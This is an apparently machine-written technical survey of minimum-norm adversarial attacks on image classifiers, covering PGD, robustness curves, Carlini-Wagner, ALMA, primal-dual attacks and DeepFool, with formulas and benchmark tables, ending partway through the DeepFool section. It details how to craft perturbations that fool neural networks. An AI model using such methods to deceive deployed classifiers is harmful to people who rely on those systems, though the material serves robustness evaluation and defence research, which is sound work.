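# Minimum-norm adversarial attacks on neural networks and their use as starting points for other attacks

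## The smallest perturbation that changes a model's decision

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph that a neural network labels correctly. A program changes the pixel values by amounts too small to notice, and the network gives the altered picture a different label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and produced an adversarial example for every image they tried on every network they studied.

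Random noise does far less damage than adversarial perturbations of the same size. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the classifier still got about half of them right. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) shows that, for a linear classifier, random noise typically has to be longer than the worst-case perturbation by a factor of the order of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input values. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, $d$ is 3,072 and the factor is roughly 55. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters a great deal, and finding a damaging one requires a search.

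A minimum-norm attack is a procedure that searches for the smallest perturbation to an input that changes the model's decision. The size of that perturbation measures how robust the model is at that input. Attacks differ widely in how small a perturbation they find and how long they take, so it can help to chain them. A fast attack finds a misclassified input, called the adversarial starting point, and a slower one then shrinks its perturbation, a step called refinement.

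### The problem

Let $x$ be an input with $d$ values between 0 and 1, let $y$ be its true class, and let $f_j(x)$ be the score that the model gives to class $j$. The model chooses the class with the highest score. The margin is the true class's score minus the highest other score:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x).$$

A negative margin means that the model misclassifies the input. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, state the minimum-norm problem in these terms:

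$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(x+\delta) < 0, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

The last condition keeps every pixel value valid. If the model already gets $x$ wrong, the solution is $\delta = 0$. This problem is untargeted, meaning that any wrong label will do. Szegedy and colleagues had posed a targeted version, in which the model must assign one particular wrong label.

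The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is exactly zero. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) defines it more broadly to include every tie for the highest score, even between two wrong classes, but an attack on a correctly classified input only has to reach a tie that involves the true class. The solution lies just beyond the nearest such point.

"Nearest" depends on the norm. Four are in common use:

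- $\ell_0$ counts the input values that changed. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling a perturbation leaves the count alone.)
- $\ell_1$ adds up the absolute changes.
- $\ell_2$ is ordinary Euclidean length.
- $\ell_\infty$ is the largest single change.

The perturbation $(0.3, -0.4, 0)$ has size 2 under $\ell_0$, 0.7 under $\ell_1$, 0.5 under $\ell_2$ and 0.4 under $\ell_\infty$. Minimising $\ell_\infty$ tends to spread a faint change over the whole image, whereas minimising $\ell_0$ or $\ell_1$ tends to make larger changes to a few pixels.

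### Fixed-budget attacks and PGD

In fixed-budget attacks, the other large family, the user sets a maximum perturbation size $\varepsilon$ in advance, and the attack looks for the most confidently misclassified input within that limit. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) explain in *AttackBench* that the minimum-norm problem is harder because misclassification is a yes-or-no condition with no gradient, so gradient descent cannot work on it directly. A minimum-norm attack has to use a smooth substitute, such as the margin, and balance it against the size of the perturbation. Minimum-norm attacks differ largely in how they strike that balance.

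Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard fixed-budget attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it both to attack networks and to train more robust ones. PGD starts at $x$ or at a random point near it, computes the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the input, and takes a step that raises the loss. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm the update is

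$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves the point back into the allowed region whenever a step has left it. Under $\ell_\infty$ this only means clipping each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original. Because the end point depends on where the run began, users often repeat PGD from several random starts and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues did so 100,000 times on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which they took as evidence that gradient methods would rarely do much better. Nothing in the procedure rewards a smaller perturbation, though. If a change of 3/255 per pixel is enough and the user has allowed 8/255, PGD will normally return something close to 8/255.

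### The robustness curve

Robust accuracy at size $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every perturbation up to that size. Plotting it against $\varepsilon$ gives the robustness curve. If $d_i$ is the smallest perturbation that fools the model on input $i$, out of $N$ inputs, then

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : d_i > \varepsilon\,\}.$$

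A minimum-norm attack estimates each $d_i$, and sorting these estimates gives the entire curve. Suppose five images have distances 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, where the model already misclassifies the first. Robust accuracy is then 80% at size 0, 60% at 0.3, 20% at 0.6 and zero from 0.9 onwards, all from one run per image. A PGD run at 0.3 shows only whether PGD can break each image at 0.3, and a point at 0.6 needs another run. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that a binary search over $\varepsilon$ for each image takes less computation than trying every size. Cinà and colleagues used such a search to include fixed-budget attacks in their benchmark. They doubled or halved $\varepsilon$ until they had bracketed the threshold, then bisected. The ten runs together were allowed the same amount of computation as one run of a minimum-norm attack.

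A single point on the curve can mislead, so *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed replacing measurements at one perturbation size with the full curve. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) gives a toy case with two classifiers. At size $\varepsilon$, one withstands every perturbation while the other fails on half the inputs. At $2\varepsilon$, the first fails on every input and the second still fails on only half. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) found pairs of published defences whose curves also cross, at sizes larger than the one the standard benchmark uses.

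### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

When an attack returns a misclassified input at distance 0.5, the true minimum is at most 0.5, and anyone can confirm this by running the model once. The result does not rule out another misclassified input at 0.3. A neural network's margin is a non-convex function of the input, so a search that follows gradients can settle in a local optimum and miss a closer solution. An attack that finds nothing is even weaker evidence, because the model may be robust or the attack may be badly tuned. Proving that no closer example exists requires a different kind of method, and computing the exact minimum is hard. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) uses formal verification for this purpose.

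A measured robustness curve therefore lies on or above the true one, so an attack never understates robust accuracy. More computation can only lower the estimate or leave it unchanged, provided that the attack keeps the closest adversarial example it has found. Some implementations return the last point they visited instead, so Cinà and colleagues recorded the closest example themselves.

Scionis and colleagues use this property to save queries. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, one defence's curve after 4,000 queries already lay below another's after 12,000, so they concluded that the remaining 8,000 queries on the weaker defence were unnecessary. This conclusion holds relative to the stronger defence's 12,000-query estimate, but that estimate is also only an upper bound, and a better attack could in principle lower it too.

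### Distance to a linear boundary

One case has an exact answer. Suppose the margin is linear, so that a perturbation $\delta$ changes it from $m$ to $m + g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the margin. To reach the boundary, $\delta$ must satisfy $g \cdot \delta = -m$. Hölder's inequality limits how much a perturbation of given size can achieve:

$$|g \cdot \delta| \le \|g\|_q \, \|\delta\|_p, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

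The norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of $\|\cdot\|_p$. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are dual to each other. Since the left side has to equal $m$, no perturbation smaller than $m/\|g\|_q$ can reach the boundary. Some perturbation always makes the inequality an equality, so the bound is also the distance:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{m}{\|g\|_q}.$$

Franceschi and colleagues prove the formula for every $p$ from 1 to infinity, and *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the smallest perturbation itself in closed form. Take a margin of 2 and a gradient of $(3, 4)$:

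| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of the gradient | Distance | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ | $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$ | $2/5 = 0.4$ | $(-0.24, -0.32)$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $3+4 = 7$ | $2/7 \approx 0.286$ | $(-2/7, -2/7)$ |
| $\ell_1$ | $\max(3,4) = 4$ | $2/4 = 0.5$ | $(0, -0.5)$ |

Each perturbation lowers the margin by exactly 2. The $\ell_\infty$ solution changes both values equally, because the norm measures only the largest change, and the $\ell_1$ solution changes only the value with the steeper gradient. The same duality explains the sign in the PGD update. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes, the direction that raises a linearised loss fastest under an $\ell_\infty$ limit is the sign of the gradient.

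The formula ignores the limits on pixel values. If the second value in the example starts at 0.3, it cannot fall by 0.5. Lowering it to zero removes 1.2 of the margin, so the first value must fall by about 0.267 to remove the other 0.8. This raises the $\ell_1$ distance from 0.5 to about 0.567.

For a neural network, the formula normally gives an estimate, but it can be exact for networks built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input unchanged. Such a network is linear within each of many small regions of the input space. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) shows that the distance is exact when the boundary, as computed from the linear piece around $x$, is no farther than the edge of the region. When the edge is closer, the distance to the edge is a guaranteed lower bound on the true minimum. Outside these cases, the estimate can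 err in either direction, and it becomes an upper bound only once the attack has produced a point that the model misclassifies.

### What a quickly found example is good for

A misclassified input from a fast attack can help a more expensive search in four ways.

The simplest way to use an adversarial example in another attack is as the first iterate. The attack of Pintor and colleagues can start from either the clean input or an adversarial point. If it starts from an adversarial point, a ten-step binary search first moves that point towards the clean input until it is near the decision boundary. They report that this can greatly speed up convergence, because the attack then uses all its remaining queries to refine the perturbation.

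The example's distance from the original input is also an upper bound on the smallest perturbation, which helps even a search that starts somewhere else. If a misclassified input is known at distance 0.5, an exhaustive search can skip everything farther away and stop earlier, and an iterative attack can cap its perturbation size at 0.5.

A third method samples randomly around the adversarial example from the fast attack. That attack has located a stretch of boundary fairly close to $x$, and the nearest point of the boundary may well be in the same neighbourhood, so samples there are more promising than samples spread over the whole space. But if the fast attack went to the wrong part of the boundary, the samples will be in the wrong place too.

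Finally, when the goal is to measure robust accuracy at one fixed perturbation size, a fast attack can filter inputs for a slower one, which then runs only on the inputs that the fast attack failed to break within that size. AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, saves time this way. In measurements by Scionis and colleagues under $\ell_\infty$, it used 192 queries on a model with a robust accuracy of zero and 6,691 on one with a robust accuracy of 67.8%. Filtering doesn't help find the smallest perturbation, because a broken input may still have a much closer adversarial example.

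### Measuring cost

Papers report how much work an attack takes in iterations, queries or seconds. Iterations are the least comparable measure because their content varies between attacks. An iteration may need only one forward pass through the model to compute the scores and one backward pass to compute the gradient, but some attacks make several passes per iteration, and others restart or tune their own settings inside the loop.

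A query is one pass through the model, but papers differ on which passes they count. Pintor and colleagues count only forward passes. Cinà and colleagues count both forward and backward passes, as do Scionis and colleagues, so 1,000 ordinary gradient steps come to 2,000 queries by their count. Any single stopping point is also somewhat arbitrary. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) instead plots each attack's success against the number of queries.

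Query counts don't include the computation an attack does between passes. Pintor and colleagues compared their attack, FMN, with an older one called FAB on a robust CIFAR-10 model under $\ell_2$. FAB needed 18 queries to come within 10% of its own final result, and FMN needed 28. But each query took 84.27 milliseconds for FAB and 24.88 for FMN, largely because FAB solves a computationally demanding projection problem at each step and computes gradients for every class. FAB therefore took about 1.5 seconds in total, and FMN took 0.7. Measuring convergence against an attack's own final result is also lenient, because the attack can converge quickly on a poor result. Here, FAB's median perturbation after 1,000 queries was 0.66, and FMN's was 0.61.

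Running time in seconds is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on the hardware, the code and the batch size. On CIFAR-10 under $\ell_2$, Cinà and colleagues found that DDN, a minimum-norm attack, and APGD, a PGD variant that sets its own step size, came equally close to the best perturbations known. APGD used fewer passes than DDN (about 1,530 against 1,996) but took longer (709 seconds against 278). Under $\ell_\infty$, with images in batches of 128, APGD took 712 seconds and a minimum-norm attack called PDPGD took 285. When they ran the images one at a time, APGD was faster, taking 10.0 seconds to PDPGD's 12.4. The two sets of timings may come from different libraries' versions of APGD, so batch size may not fully explain the reversal.

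## Carlini-Wagner and later penalty methods

Szegedy and colleagues found their adversarial examples in 2013 with a penalty method, a standard device from optimisation. A penalty method removes a constraint that is hard to handle and adds to the objective a cost for violating it. In the minimum-norm problem, the hard constraint is that the model must get the image wrong. For an image $x$ and a chosen wrong label $t$, they minimised

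$$c\,\|\delta\|_2 + L(x+\delta,\, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d,$$

where $L$ is the model's loss for label $t$, which is low when the model is confident in $t$. The constant $c$ sets the price of distance. The attack takes its usual name, L-BFGS, from the optimiser, which estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients and, in the version they used, respects the limits on pixel values by itself.

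The method chooses $c$ by line search, running a complete optimisation for each value. The paper specifies the smallest $c$ that produces the label $t$. This appears to be a mistake, because $c$ multiplies the distance, so the closest examples come from the largest $c$ that still works. The method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex in the input, but a neural network's loss is not, so the result is an approximation. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the paper's perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel have an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.7.

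### Carlini-Wagner step by step

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept this structure and replaced nearly every part of it. Their target was defensive distillation, a way of retraining a network on softened labels that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their $\ell_2$ attack, published at a conference in 2017, minimises

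$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x+\delta), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} f_i(x') - f_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right).$$

The weight $c$ now multiplies the misclassification term. With $\kappa = 0$, Carlini and Wagner's usual setting, the loss $\ell$ falls to zero as soon as label $t$ has the highest score, leaving only the distance to minimise. A positive $\kappa$ encourages a more confident misclassification. Replacing the difference of scores with the margin $m(x')$ makes the attack accept any wrong label.

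Carlini and Wagner chose this loss from seven candidates, and the quality of the examples differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst. Cross-entropy, the loss that earlier work had mostly recommended, did worst because no single weight $c$ suits it for a whole run. Near the original image, where the network is almost certain of the right label, the average gradient of the loss was about $2^{-20}$, but at the closest adversarial example it was about $2^{-1}$. A weight large enough to get the search moving is therefore far too large near the adversarial example. The raw scores change almost linearly between the two images, so a loss built from them keeps roughly the same balance with the distance throughout.

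The second change keeps pixels valid. Instead of optimising $\delta$, the attack optimises a new variable $w$, with

$$x + \delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w) + 1\right).$$

Since $\tanh$ lies between $-1$ and 1, every pixel lies between 0 and 1 whatever $w$ is. Carlini and Wagner worried that clipping pixels after each step would work poorly with optimisers that use momentum, which carry over information from previous steps, but clipping made little difference in their tests. With the chosen loss, the average distance on MNIST to the easiest wrong label was 1.94 with the change of variables and 1.95 with clipping. The later attacks described below use clipping.

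Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable, then runs for a fixed number of iterations. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum reached equally good solutions, but Adam converged much faster.

Around all this sits a binary search over $c$. If a run succeeds, the next one uses a smaller $c$, and if it fails, a larger one. The aim is the smallest $c$ that still gives the wrong label. In 70% of cases the example found at that value was within 5% of the best from any $c$, and in 98% of cases within 30%. (The true minimum may be smaller still, and finding it takes an exact solver.)

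A linear model shows what the search is looking for. Take the earlier example with a margin of 2 and a gradient of $(3, 4)$, where the boundary is 0.4 away in $\ell_2$. Minimising $\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\max(2 + g\cdot\delta,\, 0)$ gives $\delta = -\tfrac{c}{2}g$ as long as $c$ is below 0.16, and this stops short of the boundary. From 0.16 upwards the minimiser is exactly the nearest boundary point, $(-0.24, -0.32)$. In general the threshold is

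$$c^* = \frac{2m}{\|g\|_2^2}.$$

The value of $c^*$ depends on the margin and the gradient, which both vary from image to image. Multiplying all the scores by 100 divides $c^*$ by 100 but does not move the boundary.

Carlini and Wagner also used the results of earlier runs to choose where later runs start. To escape poor local optima, they restarted the $\ell_2$ attack from random points no farther from the image than the closest adversarial example found so far. Their $\ell_0$ attack calls the $\ell_2$ attack repeatedly. After each success, it freezes the pixel whose change contributed least and starts the next call from the solution just found. Starting from the previous solution made the $\ell_0$ attack about as fast as the $\ell_2$ attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

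### What a run costs

Every iteration takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so the cost per image is easy to work out:

| Search steps × iterations | Total iterations | Forward and backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 250 | 2,250 | 4,500 |
| 9 × 1,000 | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| 9 × 10,000 | 90,000 | 180,000 |
| 20 × 10,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |

The last row gives the setting Carlini and Wagner used to compare losses. A later version of Carlini's code uses nine steps of 10,000 iterations and starts with $c = 0.001$. The figures are for one starting point and one target label. To find the easiest wrong label on a ten-class task, Carlini and Wagner attacked all nine wrong labels and kept the closest result, which takes nine times as much computation.

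Most of the attack's iterations improve the result very little. Carlini and Wagner ran Adam for 10,000 iterations "for completeness", but in 92% of cases it came within 5% of its final result within 1,000. Stopping early reduces the computation somewhat. With nine search steps of up to 10,000 iterations each, *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of about 78,000 forward passes and as many backward passes on CIFAR-10. A user can also fix $c$ and skip the search, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) suggests, at the risk of choosing a poor value.

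Carlini and Wagner gave no exact running times because they had parallelised only some of the attacks and thought the comparison would be unfair. They roughly estimated that their $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) needed more than 35 hours to run the Carlini-Wagner attack on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 classes. At about two minutes per image, the attack is fast enough for an attacker with one picture but impractical for adversarial training, where a network learns from fresh adversarial examples at every step.

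### Why it became the baseline

Carlini and Wagner's $\ell_2$ attack found smaller perturbations than DeepFool, a fast attack that stops at the first misclassified point it reaches. The average perturbation to the easiest wrong label fell from 2.11 with DeepFool to 1.36 with theirs on MNIST, from 0.85 to 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.91 to 0.32 on ImageNet. Their attack succeeded on every image.

The attack also succeeded on every image against defensive distillation. Distillation had made the network's scores roughly 100 times larger, which pushed the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradients rounded to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. This left several earlier attacks without a usable gradient. A loss on the raw scores avoids the rounding, and the search over $c$ adjusts for the change of scale. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. That slightly overstates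 the result for CIFAR-10, where the average perturbation rose from 0.17 to 0.36, though this gain was far smaller than the defence's proponents had claimed.

After this, researchers could hardly claim that a new defence was robust without testing it against the Carlini-Wagner attack, and Carlini and Wagner urged designers to do so before trusting their defences. In 2018 Rony, Hafemann and colleagues still called it the most effective $\ell_2$ attack in the literature for an attacker with full access to the network.

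### Where a fixed weight goes wrong

The attack depends heavily on $c$. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that it rarely succeeded when $c$ was below 0.1. When $c$ was above 1, it always succeeded, but with larger perturbations, because the first steps follow the direction that lowers the loss fastest and ignore distance. A large $c$ does not make the minimiser worse in the linear example, but when gradient descent is run on a non-convex function, these greedy first steps can lead to a part of the boundary that isn't the closest.

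The best value of the constant also varies between images. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues found that on MNIST it ranged from $2^{-11}$ to $2^5$, a factor of about 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed higher values. The attack needs an outer search because no single constant works for all images.

Even with its search, the Carlini-Wagner attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Rony and colleagues ran it on CROWN-IBP, an MNIST network trained to make its robustness verifiable, and it found adversarial examples for only 2.6% of the images. Raising the iterations per search step from 1,000 to 10,000 made no difference. Another attack found an example for every image, at a median distance of 1.26, so anyone relying on Carlini-Wagner alone would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

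A second weakness is that the search oscillates around the decision boundary. In the linear example with $c = 1$, the gradient just short of the boundary has length 4.2 and pushes the point outwards. Just past the boundary the penalty vanishes, leaving a pull of length 0.8 back towards the image. A search with a fixed step size therefore overshoots the boundary, moves back slowly until it crosses again, and then overshoots once more. A larger $c$ makes the jump larger. Smaller steps reduce the oscillation but slow the search.

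Under $\ell_\infty$, Carlini and Wagner encountered a different kind of oscillation. This norm depends only on the largest change, so if one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less, the gradient reduces the first and leaves the second free to grow. On the next step they swap places, and the search makes no progress. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalised every change above a threshold $\tau$, solved that problem, multiplied $\tau$ by 0.9 and started again from the solution. This works, but it adds another outer loop.

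### ALMA: a weight that follows the constraint

Augmented Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty weight based on the state of the search. In the textbook version, an inner loop minimises the objective for a fixed weight, and an outer loop adjusts the weight according to how badly the solution violates the constraint, repeating until both converge. Rony and colleagues found this too slow for adversarial attacks, which usually run for a few hundred iterations. Their attack, ALMA, merges the loops and updates both the perturbation and the weight at every iteration.

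ALMA first removes the dependence on the scale of the scores. It divides the margin by the gap between the highest and the third-highest score:

$$d(x') = \frac{m(x')}{f_{(1)}(x') - f_{(3)}(x')}.$$

Like the margin, $d$ is negative exactly when the model is wrong, but multiplying all the scores by 100 no longer changes it. The attack then minimises distance plus a penalty $P(d)$ with two parameters, a multiplier $\mu$ and a steepness $\rho$:

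$$P(d) = \begin{cases} \mu d + \mu\rho d^2 + \tfrac{1}{6}\rho^2 d^3 & \text{if } d \ge 0, \\[4pt] \dfrac{\mu d}{1 - \rho d} & \text{if } d < 0. \end{cases}$$

The slope of $P$ at the boundary is $\mu$. It is steeper where the model is still right and flatter where it is wrong, and ALMA uses the slope at the current point to update the multiplier:

$$\mu \leftarrow \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)P'(d), \qquad x' \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(x' - \eta\,\nabla_{x'}\left[D(x',x) + P(d)\right]\right).$$

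Here $D$ is the distance, $\eta$ the step size and $\alpha$ a smoothing constant. Suppose $\mu = \rho = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.9$. If the image is still correctly classified with $d = 0.5$, the slope is 2.125 and $\mu$ rises to about 1.11. If it is misclassified with $d = -0.5$, the slope is about 0.44 and $\mu$ falls to about 0.94. Every ten iterations, ALMA multiplies $\rho$ by 1.2 if it has found no adversarial example and $d$ has not fallen by at least 5%.

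On one MNIST image, the smoothing reduced the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71. Without it, $\mu$ spiked at regular intervals, and each spike made the perturbation larger. ALMA also keeps its step size constant until it finds a misclassified point, then gradually shrinks the step size to a hundredth of its initial value, so a single run both finds a starting point and refines it.

Rony and colleagues reported passes through the network rather than seconds. Carlini-Wagner had 9 × 10,000 iterations, and the table gives median $\ell_2$ perturbations:

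| Network | Carlini-Wagner | ALMA, 100 iterations | ALMA, 1,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.32 |
| MNIST, adversarial training (TRADES) | 2.28 | 1.74 | 1.55 |
| MNIST, CROWN-IBP | fails on 97% of images | 4.96 | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ adversarial training | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ImageNet, geometric mean of three networks | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

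On the CIFAR-10 networks, the perturbations are only slightly smaller, and the main gain is that the attack needs 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes instead of tens of thousands of each. The perturbations shrink by about 32% on the TRADES network and about 39% on ImageNet, but on another MNIST network, with $\ell_2$ adversarial training, the median falls only from 2.69 to 2.59. More iterations would not have helped Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet, since its perturbations also averaged 0.57 with a tenth as many.

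### PDGD and PDPGD: two players

Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, describe the same problem as a game. One player chooses the perturbation and wants the total cost to be low. The other chooses the penalty weight and wants violations of the constraint to be expensive. Carlini-Wagner in effect lets the first player finish before the second may move. In primal-dual gradient descent, or PDGD, both move at every iteration:

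$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\left(\delta - \theta_\delta \nabla_\delta\left[\lambda_1\|\delta\| + \lambda_2 \log\left(1 + e^{m(x+\delta)}\right)\right]\right), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \Pi_\Lambda\left(\lambda + \theta_\lambda \nabla_\lambda\left[\lambda_2 v(\delta)\right]\right).$$

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are positive and sum to 1, and $\theta_\delta$ and $\theta_\lambda$ are the step sizes. $\Pi$ keeps the pixels valid, and $\Pi_\Lambda$ keeps the weights in their allowed range. The violation $v$ is 1 while the model is still right and 0 once it is wrong. The first player uses a smooth function of the margin because it needs gradients, while the second can use the exact violation $v$ because it only needs to know whether the model is wrong. $\lambda_2$ rises while the model is still right and can fall once it is wrong. Matyasko and Chau make the weight updates on a logarithmic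 scale, which keeps the weights positive, and smooth them with a moving average, much as ALMA does.

PDGD needs the gradient of the norm, which is awkward for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ and useless for $\ell_0$, where it is zero almost everywhere. The proximal version, PDPGD, takes a gradient step on the loss alone and then shrinks the result in a way that suits the norm:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\left(\mathrm{prox}\left(\delta - \theta_\delta \nabla_\delta L\right)\right), \qquad \mathrm{prox}(v) = \arg\min_u \left(s\|u\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\|u - v\|_2^2\right),$$

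where $L$ is the smooth loss and $s$ grows with the ratio $\lambda_1/\lambda_2$. The proximal step has a direct solution for each norm. For $v = (0.3, -0.4, 0.02)$ and $s = 0.2$:

- Under $\ell_1$, every value moves 0.2 towards zero and small ones vanish, giving $(0.1, -0.2, 0)$.
- Under $\ell_2$, the whole vector shrinks by the same factor, giving about $(0.18, -0.24, 0.01)$.
- Under $\ell_\infty$, only the largest values come down, to a common level, giving $(0.25, -0.25, 0.02)$.

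The $\ell_\infty$ step reduces both large pixel changes at once, so the oscillation between pixels that Carlini and Wagner encountered does not arise, and the attack needs no decreasing threshold. For $\ell_0$, the step sets all values below a cut-off to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each iteration still takes one forward and one backward pass, and the shrinking step adds very little computation.

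Matyasko and Chau ran 500 iterations from each of several random starts, then ran another 500 from the best perturbation. They measured running time for 1,000 images on one graphics card. Each cell below lists, in order, the average $\ell_2$ perturbation for an ordinary network, the average for a network with $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training, and the running time. The primal-dual attack used 10 or 100 restarts on the first two datasets and 1 or 10 on Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They report PDGD and PDPGD under one label.

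| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner | Primal-dual, fewer restarts | Primal-dual, more restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01; 2.08; 3,758 s | 0.98; 1.11; 122 s | 0.98; 1.06; 965 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.213; 0.728; 15,230 s | 0.204; 0.699; 1,157 s | 0.202; 0.695; 10,054 s |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.75; 2.34; 36,451 s | 0.39; 2.17; 5,127 s | 0.38; 2.10; 29,335 s |

With fewer restarts, the attack was 31 times faster than Carlini-Wagner on MNIST, 13 times on CIFAR-10 and 7 times on Restricted ImageNet. The extra restarts removed most of this speed advantage and barely improved the $\ell_2$ results. As in ALMA's tests, the gap between Carlini-Wagner and the best attack is wide on an adversarially trained MNIST network, and it also appears in robust accuracy. At one perturbation size on MNIST, Carlini-Wagner's estimate of robust accuracy was 63.9 percentage points higher than the best attack's, whereas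 on CIFAR-10 the difference never exceeded 2.8 points.

The Restricted ImageNet result for the ordinary network calls for some caution. Carlini-Wagner's average of 0.75 is worse than the 0.54 that DeepFool reached in 173 seconds, even though DeepFool does not minimise the perturbation further once it has found one. Matyasko and Chau had cut Carlini-Wagner to 1,000 iterations per search step on this dataset and list a single learning rate for it, while they picked the best of three for their own attack, so part of the gap probably comes from a badly tuned baseline. Cinà and colleagues complain more generally that each new attack beats its predecessors in a set-up its inventors chose, with different settings and different numbers of passes. That applies to both papers, although their results agree well enough that the saving in computation is hard to doubt.

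### How much of the problem remains

Neither method needs a search over $c$ for each image, but both have other settings to tune. ALMA needs only modest tuning, with one initial step length per distance measure and one smoothing constant per iteration budget, the same for all datasets and networks. The primal-dual attacks need more, since Matyasko and Chau searched for a learning rate for each network and dataset. ALMA also needs enough iterations for the weight to settle. On CROWN-IBP, its median perturbation was almost four times as large after 100 iterations as after 1,000.

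Oscillation is weaker but still occurs, because the weight rises when the model classifies the point correctly and falls when it doesn't, which keeps pushing the point back and forth across the decision boundary. Smoothing and shrinking step sizes reduce these swings. Both attacks also return the closest misclassified point they have visited, so a late swing wastes iterations but doesn't make the result worse.

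Even with an adaptive weight, a run can end in a poor local optimum because the network's margin is still not convex. The problem is clearest under $\ell_1$. On the MNIST network with $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training, going from 10 restarts to 100 cut the average $\ell_1$ perturbation from 2.59 to 2.32, which means that many of the runs with 10 restarts had missed closer adversarial examples.

Attacks that search over $c$ in an outer loop sometimes still find smaller perturbations than later methods. EAD, an $\ell_1$ relative of Carlini-Wagner that uses this search, reached an average perturbation of 40.4 on the Restricted ImageNet network with $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training, against 47.9 for Matyasko and Chau's primal-dual attack with ten restarts. The primal-dual attack lost only this one of 36 comparisons of average perturbation. Rony and colleagues had a similar result with LPIPS,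 a distance that compares images by the features a neural network extracts from them. On CIFAR-10, a Carlini-Wagner attack adapted to LPIPS found a typical distance of 0.0047, against 0.0060 for ALMA, but used more than six times as many passes.

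## DeepFool, SuperDeepFool and FAB: stepping to a linear approximation of the boundary

Penalty methods use most of their iterations to balance distance against misclassification. If the margin were linear, this balancing would be unnecessary, because a single step of known length would reach the nearest boundary point. DeepFool, SuperDeepFool and FAB avoid the need for a penalty weight by treating the network as linear around the current point, stepping to where the boundary would then be, and linearising again to correct the error.

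### DeepFool step by step

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, wanted to measure the robustness of networks too large for L-BFGS. Their attack starts at the image, $x_0 = x$. Let $y$ be the label that the network gives to $x$. At the current point $x_i$, the attack computes for every other class $k$ the gap between the two scores and the gradient that closes this gap:

$$\Delta_k = f_y(x_i) - f_k(x_i), \qquad w_k = \nabla f_k(x_i) - \nabla f_y(x_i).$$

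If the scores were linear, the boundary with class $k$ would lie at distance $\Delta_k / \|w_k\|_2$. DeepFool picks the class $l$ with the smallest distance and steps straight to that boundary:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \frac{\Delta_l}{\|w_l\|_2^2}\, w_l.$$

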